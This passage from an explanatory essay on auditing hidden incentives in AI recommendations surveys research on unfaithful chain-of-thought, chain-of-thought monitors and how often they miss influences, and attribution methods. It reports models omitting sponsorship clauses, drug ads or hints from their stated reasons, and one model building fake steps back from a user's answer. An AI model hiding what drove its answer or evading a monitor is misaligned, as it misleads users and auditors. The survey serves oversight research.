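Young tested the same six kinds of hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user.

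A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models recognising the influence and then suppressing it. That may be too strong, because a keyword search can match a mention of the influence that doesn't admit it affected the answer. Final answers are also usually shorter than the reasoning, so they may omit the influence just for brevity. Still, the lower figure is the relevant one for users who see only the answer.

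These rates depend heavily on the classification method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to agreement with the user, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore reflect differences in the classifiers rather than the models.

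Models acknowledge some kinds of hints much more often than others. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models solving mathematics problems acknowledged a correct hint more than 80% of the time when it was an equation to work through, but often less than 10% of the time when it simply stated the answer. A natural explanation is that a model has to write an equation down to use it but can copy an answer without comment. A clause that names an airline looks more like a stated answer than an equation.

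According to Young, Cornish and Rogers found another asymmetry when they tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that carries over to shopping, a model would mention a clause in its reasoning more often when the clause plainly works against the customer than when it seems harmless, but nobody has tested this on sponsorship.

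### A drug advertisement beside the question

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026, Omar and colleagues, from Harvard and Mount Sinai in New York, gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. They analysed 258,559 responses, according to Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. Each case came either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the same patient details and treatment options. In the main experiment, the model chose among four drugs. The advertisement tested something slightly different from a clause because it described its product without asking the model to recommend it, as Jeannot (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a summary for doctors.

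The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, at least 26% of the choices of the advertised drug would not have happened without the ad. The effect varied across models. Jeannot reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models, increases of 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models. In four combinations of model and case, the share of responses choosing the advertised drug rose from 0% without the ad to 100% with it.

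A doctor checking the answers for mistakes would have found few. Shryock reports that the shift was often among drugs that were all clinically appropriate, and that the ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. The answers' stated confidence did not change either.

In a subset of responses where the models wrote free text, they mentioned the advertisement 29.9% of the time. This rate doesn't measure faithfulness, because many of those answers would have been the same without the ad, so there was no influence to admit. GPT-4.1 mentioned the ad in 5% of responses. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned it most often, in 56%, even though the ad had no clear effect on its choices. A model may mention an ad in order to dismiss it. To measure faithfulness, a researcher would have to look only at cases where the ad changed the choice, as Chen and colleagues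 did with their hints.

The ads' influence was clearer in the models' arguments. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% for responses that chose something else. Part of this gap would exist without any advertising, because a defense of a drug and an ad for it will both list its merits. A better comparison would use responses in which the model chose the same drug without having seen the ad. If a gap remained, it would suggest that the ad influenced the choice partly by supplying reasons. The model's justification would then accurately report arguments that affected its choice, and would omit only that they came from an ad.

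The experiment put a single ad directly into the question and asked one question per conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT's ads stay outside the text the model reads, so the result is less a guide to them than to cases where promotional material gets into the prompt, perhaps through a web page the assistant has fetched.

### What a monitor catches

A company with a million conversations a day can't have people read all the reasoning, so it would use another language model as a monitor. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) measured how often a monitor notices an influence that changed the answer. They took tasks on which seven reasoning models had a stable default answer, then added a detail that was irrelevant to the task's stated criteria but pushed the models toward a different answer. When the task was to choose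 a flight, for instance, the detail could be that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices.

Each detail came in two versions. In the explicit version, the prompt included an instruction to act on the detail and hide having done so. In the implicit version, the detail appeared without an instruction, usually as a passing remark. A monitor built on GPT-5 read the chain of thought. It was given the detail to look for but not told whether the answer had changed. The detection rate is the share of changed answers for which the monitor flagged the detail as an influence.

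| Task | Example of a detail | Detection, explicit | Detection, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | An airline's labour practices | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | The poet is vegan | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | Correct answers in the examples follow a pattern | 60% | About 19% |
| Choosing a library for a piece of code | A colleague's preference | 94% | 93% |

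The order to conceal did not work very well, because the instructions tended to appear in the chain of thought, where the monitor could read them. The passing remark, which nobody had asked the model to hide, was much harder to detect in two of the four tasks. Duzan and Cooper Stickland argue that researchers have been too optimistic about monitors because they have mostly tested them in the explicit setting.

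Coding was the exception, with nearly the same detection rate in both versions. Detection rates also varied widely between models on the same task. On the multiple-choice questions, the monitor detected 75% of the implicit influences on Grok 3 Mini but only 5% of those on the other six models. In the everyday choices, no model's detection rate exceeded 40% in the implicit version.

These figures come from one kind of monitor under favourable conditions, since it knew which detail to look for and a real monitor rarely would. Human labellers agreed with its verdicts in 88.3% of 120 sampled cases. For the three Claude models, the monitor could read only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic's service doesn't return the full text, which might have contained more.

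Operators can also reduce detection without meaning to. Some ordinary additions to the system prompt lowered the implicit detection rate from 16% to 5% on everyday choices, from 57% to 25% on ratings, and from 93% to 57% on coding. The models still changed their answers on everyday choices nearly as often. A regulator who measured the detection rate under one version of the travel company's prompt could not assume it would hold after the company rewrote the prompt.

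### Where a sponsorship clause falls

The Solvane clause openly tells the model what to do, as the explicit instruction did, but doesn't tell it to conceal anything, so it matches neither version. The explicit version added both an instruction to act and an instruction to conceal, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. If an instruction to act is enough to make the influence visible, the model should mention the clause in its reasoning about as often as it mentioned the explicit instructions. If detection depends on the instruction to conceal, the model may omit the clause as often as it omitted the remark about labour practices.

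The instruction to act seems the likelier cause, because reasoning models often restate the prompt's instructions before they decide. The sponsored flights provide some accidental evidence for this. Maier and colleagues' judge mistakenly counted mentions of sponsorship in the reasoning as disclosure to the customer, and it flagged almost no concealment. So when the judge had access to the reasoning, the sponsorship was apparently almost always mentioned there, although Wu and colleagues found that the replies usually left it out.

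An auditor with the travel company's logs might therefore find the clause in most of the chains of thought. That would be good evidence that the model considered the clause, but weaker evidence that the clause determined the recommendation, because a model can discuss the clause at length and still recommend Norrick. The auditor could compare how the reasoning treats the clause in answers that recommend each airline. If the reasoning behind Solvane recommendations includes "the operator wants Solvane, so I'll lead with it", then the clause is the stated reason, and the auditor can confirm its influence with paired runs on a sample.

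Softer wording would make the clause more like a passing remark. For example, the system prompt might say only that Solvane Air had been the company's partner for ten years. The model would then have no request to restate, but it might still lean towards Solvane, as many models leaned towards the advertised drugs. In that case, the 16% detection rate would be the more relevant warning.

### Measuring faithfulness factor by factor

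A recommendation usually rests on several factors, and an explanation may accurately report some of them but omit others. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures each factor separately. In the opening example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations frequently cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. After the swap, one explanation credited the 54-year-old woman's life experience.

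The method generalises this comparison. A second language model lists the factors in a question and writes versions of it in which one factor has a different value or is missing. The causal effect of factor *C* is the average distance between the model's answers to the changed question and its answers to the original:

CE(*C*) = average over changes *c*′ of Σ *P*(*y* | *c*′) ln [ *P*(*y* | *c*′) / *P*(*y* | original) ]

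where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. This distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the change makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. If Solvane's share is 62% with the clause and 20% without it, the clause has an effect of 0.2 ln(0.2/0.62) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.38), or about 0.37.

The explanation-implied effect, EE(*C*), is the share of explanations that present *C* as having influenced the answer, averaged over the original question and its changed versions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across all the factors in the question. It is 1 when the explanations cite factors in proportion to their influence. Here are some invented figures for the Lisbon flight.

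| Factor | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship clause | 0.37 | 0% |
| Price | 0.13 | 20% |
| Punctuality | 0.05 | 90% |
| Baggage allowance | 0.01 | 70% |

The correlation is −0.86. In this example the assistant talks most about what mattered least.

Real models did better than that, though not very well. On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. These estimates are uncertain enough that the ranking of the models could easily be wrong. In one medical case, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers (0.32), but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

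One of the social-bias questions resembles a case of hidden incentives in the weights. It describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. The models almost always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, though his actions were just as ambiguous. The researchers attribute the difference to safety training that discourages a choice when social identity is involved. This influence is benign, but it came from the developer and was missing from the models' explanations.

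The overall score can mislead an auditor who cares about one factor. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although wealth had a causal effect of 0.28 and only 2% of the model's explanations cited it. An assistant could accurately report the influence of price, punctuality and baggage, never mention the sponsor, and still get a respectable score. For a hidden incentive, the row for the clause is the one to report. The other rows help check whether the reasons the assistant gave actually influenced its recommendation.

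This method takes far more runs than asking the model for an explanation. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of each question, and pooled information across questions because a correlation over only three or four factors is unreliable. The model that edits the questions sometimes makes mistakes, and the method can fail when factors are correlated, as an airline's fares and its reputation might be.

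### Asking a model for its weights

An explanation may omit a factor because the model has no means of reporting it, or because the model could report it and doesn't bring it up. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied what models can report when someone asks directly. They invented 100 shoppers, each of whom made one kind of choice. One was Macbeth, choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each shopper had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The shopper always took the option with the higher total

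*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

where *aᵢ* is the option's value on attribute *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, meaning that they trained the finished models further, on 50 choices by each shopper. The training examples contained the choices but never the weights.

The researchers then estimated the weights each model was using from thousands of new choices, and asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the researchers asked the original models, which had not had the training, the same questions. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports were not guesses based on what condo buyers usually want. The trained models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because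 each report came in a fresh conversation.

After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result for people, about 0.80. The training also raised the correlations for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%.

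The models in the experiment could describe preferences that existed only in their weights, which is encouraging for detecting trained-in incentives. A developer could try the same approach with "is a partner of the operator" as one of the attributes, and ask the model how much that attribute affects its recommendations.

Asking a model whether a hidden incentive drove its recommendation would be a harder test than the original. The researchers named every attribute in their questions, but an auditor who doesn't suspect a sponsorship wouldn't think to ask about one. Nothing in the training encouraged the models to misreport, whereas a developer who trained in a bias might also train the model to deny it. The answers also describe how a model weighs things in general, while the user wants to know about one recommendation. Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the models describe themselves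 accurately. The models may be looking inward in some sense, or fine-tuning may have taught them to make certain choices and, as a side effect, to give matching descriptions of themselves. For an auditor, the mechanism matters less than the accuracy, as long as the accuracy holds for the kind of preference in question.

The control with the original models is worth copying in any audit that relies on explanations. An auditor can show another model the two flights and the recommendation, but not the clause, and ask why an assistant might have picked Solvane. If that model gives the same explanation, citing punctuality and baggage, the assistant's own explanation may contain nothing beyond what an outsider would guess.

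### When an explanation is worth reading

Explanations are easy to obtain, and they can help an auditor choose which factors to test with paired runs. If the assistant cites punctuality, the auditor can test that by editing the punctuality record. Explanations can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Baker and colleagues have argued, in a paper that Young discusses, that a chain of thought can help a monitor catch bad behaviour even if it is not a complete record of the model's computation.

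A model's stated reasons are more reliable when it can't reach its answer without writing out the steps. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by splitting the details in their prompts into separate facts. For example, one prompt originally stated that an airline's parent company had violated wage laws. The rewritten version scattered facts that linked the airline to a contractor and the contractor to a fine, so the model had to find and combine these links to act on the information. On the everyday choices that they could rewrite this way, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 6% to 76%, but for Grok 3 Mini only from 31% to 33%. On the coding task, where the monitor already caught most influences, the rate stayed about the same.

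Even then, the monitor missed about half of the changed answers. Stronger models could also handle longer chains without writing out their reasoning. Six links were enough to make most of the models write it out, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 required 15. As models improve, fewer influences may need written reasoning.

This effect would do little to help a monitor detect the Solvane clause, because "Recommend our partner" takes only one step to follow. It might help much more with a complicated incentive. If the system prompt contained a table of commission rates by airline, route and month, with a bonus above a certain fare, the model would probably have to write out its calculation of which flight earned the most, and a monitor could read the arithmetic.

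An admission in the model's reasoning deserves much more weight than silence. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a particular influence did or did not change an answer, and that a monitor reading the reasoning never raises a false alarm. If the monitor detects 16% of real influences and finds nothing, the probability that the influence changed the answer falls only from 50% to 46%. With a detection rate of 62% it falls to 28%, and with 93% to about 7%. The auditor therefore needs to know the detection rate for that kind of influence before treating an explanation that doesn't mention it as evidence, and measuring that rate takes paired runs. Duzan and Cooper Stickland suggest that a monitor with access to the model's activations might catch some influences that a monitor reading only its text misses.

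## Attributing the answer to words and internal features

A paired run tests a sentence the auditor already suspects. But the travel company's system prompt fills a page, and the sentence that favours Solvane might not name it. An instruction to stress punctuality, for example, could also favour Solvane. Some attribution methods score every sentence of a prompt by how much it contributed to an answer. Others score features inside the model and can suggest how a sentence had its effect.

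### Scoring every sentence

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. For an answer *R*, a prompt *C* and a sentence *sᵢ* in that prompt, the score is

*τ*ᵢ = log *p*(*R* | *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without *sᵢ*).

In leave-one-out, the auditor deletes one sentence of the prompt at a time, feeds the original answer back in, and reads off the probability of each of its tokens. In a paired run, the model writes a new answer. A prompt of 100 sentences takes 101 passes through the model, one with the full prompt and one for each deletion. Like paired runs that delete one sentence at a time, leave-one-out misses redundant sentences.

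Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, deleted sentences at random instead, each with probability one half, and repeated this with different random choices. They then fitted a formula that predicts the probability *p* of the original answer from the sentences that remain:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d *v*_d

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is still in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and the weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The formula is a linear surrogate, a simple approximation of the model's behaviour on this one answer. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, which suits the data because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. With so few nonzero weights to find, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Scoring an answer still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating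 it.

The weights are changes in log-odds. When Llama-3-70B named Steven Wilson as an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, a sentence about the album had a weight of 7.96. By the formula, the presence of that sentence multiplied the odds of the model's statement by e^7.96, or nearly 2,900.

In tests on summaries and question answering with two small models, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding the sentences that most affected the answer's probability. The experiment closest to a hidden incentive involved prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a document the model reads. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time.

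A sponsorship clause is probably harder to detect because it adds a preference without overriding the user's request, so what the user wrote also influences the answer. Ranking first is weak evidence that the clause drove the recommendation, because every answer has a top-ranked sentence, even when the model would have made the same recommendation without the clause. The auditor needs to look at the size of the score.

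### Gradients and attention

Gradient methods measure how fast the answer's log-probability changes as each number in a token's vector changes, without deleting anything. One backward pass, a run through the network in reverse, gives these rates for every token. A common score for a sentence is the sum of the absolute values of its tokens' rates.

A rate of change at one point can be misleading. In a choice between two airlines, Solvane's probability *p* changes with its score at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 99%. A clause that has made Solvane almost certain can therefore have a tiny gradient. The method of integrated gradients corrects for this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a neutral input *x*′, such as blank tokens, to the real input *x*:

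IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

*F* is the quantity to explain, usually the log-probability of the answer. The scores of all the inputs add up to exactly *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the change in *F* between the neutral input and the actual one. In practice, approximating the integral takes dozens of backward passes. The result depends on the choice of neutral input, and the points along the line are blends of word vectors that don't correspond to any text.

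Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, and each head assigns weights to earlier tokens that determine how much information it takes from them. Using these weights to judge which tokens influenced the answer requires less computation, since the model computes them anyway, but a large weight does not imply a large influence. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that one can often alter attention weights without changing the output much. In the ContextCite tests, the average attention weight was nearly as accurate as ContextCite for a Llama model but poor for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

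Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that some heads are much better guides than others. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient *θ*ₕ for each head *h* and scores a sentence by

score(*sᵢ*) = Σₕ *θ*ₕ *A*ₕ(*sᵢ*)

where *A*ₕ(*sᵢ*) is the attention that head *h* gives to the sentence while the model writes the answer. The coefficients come from random deletions on 2,000 training examples, 32 for each, which costs about 64,000 passes. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass. AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a fresh surrogate to each answer with many deletions, and consistently more accurate than plain gradients or average attention. A company with a million conversations a day could afford to run it on all of them.

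AT2 treats each sentence separately, so it can't capture the combined effect of two sentences. It also can't fully separate what supported the model's answer from what supported the one it nearly gave. If the model assigns 50% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", it probably attends to words relevant to both, regardless of which one is sampled. Similarly, when the model chooses between Solvane and Norrick, its heads may attend to the budget sentence as much as to the clause, although the two have opposite effects on the recommendation.

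### Which words of the answer to explain

All these methods explain the probability of some fixed piece of text, and the choice of text can decide the result. Suppose the user had also mentioned a large suitcase, and the assistant wrote "I recommend Solvane" followed by a sentence on how well its baggage allowance would suit her. The log-probability of the answer splits into two parts:

log *p*(answer) = log *p*("Solvane") + log *p*(justification | "Solvane")

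With the rates from the earlier example, deleting the clause lowers Solvane's probability from 62% to 20%, which reduces the log-probability by ln(0.62/0.20), or 1.1. Deleting the mention of the suitcase might not affect the choice of airline, but it would make a sentence about her suitcase very unlikely and could easily reduce the answer's log-probability by 6. Attribution over the whole answer would then rank the suitcase far above the clause. When a model justifies its choice afterward, it can cite user needs that didn't affect the choice, so a heat map over the whole paragraph may mostly highlight the user's own words.

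The auditor should therefore attribute only the airline's name. ContextCite allows this by taking the text before the name as given, but the clause may already have influenced that text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence traces back to the context, but the second may appear to have no source because it follows from the first. Similarly, if the assistant remarks on Norrick's strict baggage rules before naming Solvane, the clause may get a low score for the name because its influence came through the earlier remark.

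A chain of thought causes the same problem on a larger scale. An auditor can treat sentences of the reasoning as sources, as AT2 does, and then attribute the most important ones to the prompt, but each step adds its own errors.

### When sentences interact

Shapley values come from the theory of how to divide the gains of a joint effort. To calculate them, one adds the parts of the prompt in every possible order, records how much each part changes the result when added, and averages over the orders. Here are invented probabilities of a Solvane recommendation with and without each of two parts, the sponsorship clause and the user's sentence about her budget.

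| | No budget sentence | Budget sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Clause | 0.80 | 0.62 |

If the clause joins first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80. If it joins after the budget sentence, it raises it from 0.20 to 0.62. The Shapley values are

clause: ½ [(0.80 − 0.50) + (0.62 − 0.20)] = ½ (0.30 + 0.42) = +0.36

budget: ½ [(0.20 − 0.50) + (0.62 − 0.80)] = ½ (−0.30 − 0.18) = −0.24

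They add up to +0.12, the difference between the full prompt (0.62) and the prompt with neither sentence (0.50).

The clause's score of 0.36 is the average of two effects. The clause raises the probability by 30 points for a customer who mentions no budget and by 42 for one who does. The user in the example mentioned a budget, so the right figure for her is 42 points, which is also what paired runs would measure. The single score doesn't show that the clause has the largest effect on customers who asked for something cheap. The budget sentence lowers the probability by 30 points without the clause but only 18 with it, so the clause cancels two-fifths of the effect of her request.

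The interaction also appears in log-odds, where the clause adds 1.39 without the budget sentence and 1.88 with it. A ContextCite formula fitted to these four prompts would average the two numbers, which would again hide the difference between them. An auditor can avoid this by reporting the effect of the clause separately for different kinds of request.

For longer prompts, Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a similar linear formula, but it gives the random deletions different weights. ContextCite weights them equally, and in a direct comparison it found more influential sentences, especially with few deletions. Both methods produce scores even when adding up each sentence's separate effect describes the model poorly, as when either of two sentences is enough to produce the recommendation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few random deletions out of the fit and checking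 whether the formula predicts their results.

Deletion can also create prompts that nobody would write. If a context says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. A system prompt might say "Solvane Air is our partner. Where possible, recommend its flights." Without the first sentence, the second no longer identifies an airline. Random deletion removes about half of the prompt at a time, which can include the sentence that tells the model it is a travel assistant. In training, AT2 hides the tokens from the attention heads and leaves the rest in position, but this doesn't repair the broken references.

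### The operator's words or the user's

Some recent research examines whether an output came from the operator's instructions or the user's, mostly for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) labels each behaviour with one root cause, such as a user instruction, a system instruction, a stored memory or a tool, and can add a chain of other contributing components. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) includes cases where the model doing the attribution must pick exactly one policy from the system message. Naming one source works well when a single rule triggered an action, but less well for the flight to Lisbon, where the answer depends on how the model weighs the clause against the budget.

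Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, came closest to separating recommendations driven by an incentive from those that only happen to match it, although they studied what models write about their answers and not the models' activations. They gave models short questions with a suggested answer and asked them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. To check that line, the researchers removed the suggestion and collected four new answers. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four runs without it, and as non-influential if the model still gave that answer at least three times.

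Nine of eleven frontier models credited at most 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues then trained open models on corrected versions of the final line. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential items that the model credited and the share of non-influential items that it left out, so chance is 0.50.

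| Where the suggested answer came from | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| A tool | 0.72 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.86 |
| A note in the system prompt | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.58 |

Even among answers that agreed with the user's suggestion, the trained models could partly distinguish those that depended on it from those that didn't, with balanced accuracies of 0.69 to 0.82. But the training barely helped with notes in the system prompt, where a sponsorship clause would be. After training, the DeepSeek model credited only 20% of the influential notes. The training data contained no such notes, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether adding them would help.

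The notes in that experiment contained answers to factual questions and no instruction for the model to favour anyone. A search for studies that apply attribution to sponsored prompts found none, so the accuracy of these methods on a clause like Solvane's is unknown.

### Building a graph of the model's computation

A high score for the clause doesn't explain how the clause raised Solvane's probability. The model might have represented Solvane as a partner and favoured it for that reason, or the extra mention of the name might have been enough to raise the probability. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed attribution graphs to trace the steps from prompt to output, one output token at a time.

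Raw activations are hard to trace because each number in them plays a part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore built a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention but replaces the other operation in each layer, the one that transforms each token's vector separately, with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network of features, like those of a sparse autoencoder, except that its task is to reproduce the operation's output from its input. Each feature reads the vector at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

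*a*^ℓ = JumpReLU( *W*enc^ℓ *x*^ℓ )

*ŷ*^ℓ = *W*dec^(1→ℓ) *a*¹ + … + *W*dec^(ℓ→ℓ) *a*^ℓ

Here *x*^ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, *a*^ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and *ŷ*^ℓ is the estimate of the original operation's output. JumpReLU sets small values to zero, so few features are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

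That error is too large to ignore. In a small 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the missing part at each layer and token as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the features are right because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss.

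With attention fixed, the direct effects between features are linear. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its input. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Solvane" might receive +1.8 from a feature for business partners, +0.6 from one for punctuality, −1.0 from one for low budgets and +0.5 from error nodes, for a total of +1.9. The partner feature would be the largest contributor, though more than a quarter of the total would have no explanation.

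A full graph can have millions of edges. Software removes those with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. A researcher then labels each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it, and groups similar features by hand. (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.)

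Researchers read the graph backwards from the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, without going through Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is evidence for the route through Texas.

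### Working backwards from the user's answer

In one case from the same study, a hint from the user shaped the model's reasoning. The user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model can't compute this cosine directly. It wrote out steps that gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4.

In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promoted the figure in the answer. The model had worked backwards from the user's number to a cosine that would produce it, then presented the cosine as a step on the way. (With the angle in radians the true value is about 0.76, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place, and checking the figure would not reveal where it came from.)

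Lindsey and colleagues checked this interpretation by suppressing each group of features in the original model. Activity fell in the groups that the graph placed downstream, and the response moved away from 0.8. They also changed the number the user suggested, and the chain of thought consistently ended at the new number. In a comparison problem that used the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer.

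Changing the suggested number is a form of paired run, and it alone shows that the hint determined the result. The graph also showed how the hint led to the result, which revealed that the model built its written steps to reach an answer it already had. An auditor of the Lisbon recommendation might hope to find something similar, such as a feature for Solvane's partnership that led the model to favour the airline before mentioning punctuality.

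The case was easier than a real audit because the problem was artificial and the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph didn't show why the model used the hint. The researchers suspect that features related to pleasing the user were involved, but the method can't confirm it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes.

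### Where graphs fail

For recommendations, the method's most serious gap is that it does not explain attention. It holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the first token. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in which of three years World War II ended, the graph for its answer, "B", traced back to a feature active just after the letter "(B)" in the list of options. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

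Choosing between two listed flights is much like answering a multiple-choice question. The clause might work mainly by directing the model's attention to Solvane's line in the search results, and the model would then copy the name from that line. The graph would show a strong path from that line to the recommendation and little or nothing from the clause, even if the clause had determined the recommendation.

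Graphs can also miss an influence because they show only active features by default. If the clause suppressed a feature for "the cheapest flight is best", that feature would be absent. Error nodes can hide a large part of a path too. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back through features to the words of the prompt. It was 0.61 in a representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which tests a newer way of training transcoders, reports an average of 0.617 over 100 prompts. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but in both, nearly two-fifths of the influence came from error nodes.

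The features may also reach the answer through different steps from the original model. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, describes a toy model with a known multi-step computation. Cross-layer transcoders reproduced its behaviour as a sum of single steps, and the usual pressure to keep few features active encouraged this. In the Lisbon case, a graph might show a direct link from the clause to "Solvane" when the model had reasoned through an idea of partnership. Someone checking whether the model represented the incentive would then wrongly conclude that it hadn't.

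For these reasons, a graph with a clear path from the clause is much more informative than one without. A clear path gives the auditor a specific claim to test by changing activations. Lindsey and colleagues warn that using their method and finding no problem should only modestly reduce suspicion, because there is a significant chance of having missed one.

Building and reading graphs also takes work. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds them, but only for models that already have trained transcoders. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes when a graph works well, but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture. At that rate, a company could examine a few disputed recommendations but not all of a day's conversations.

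## Probes that read influence from activations

A probe is much quicker to run than an attribution graph because it only computes a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of activations the model has already produced, so the travel company could run one on every conversation. Nearly all the work is in training the probe, and what it detects depends on which examples the auditor trains it to separate.

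### Training a probe

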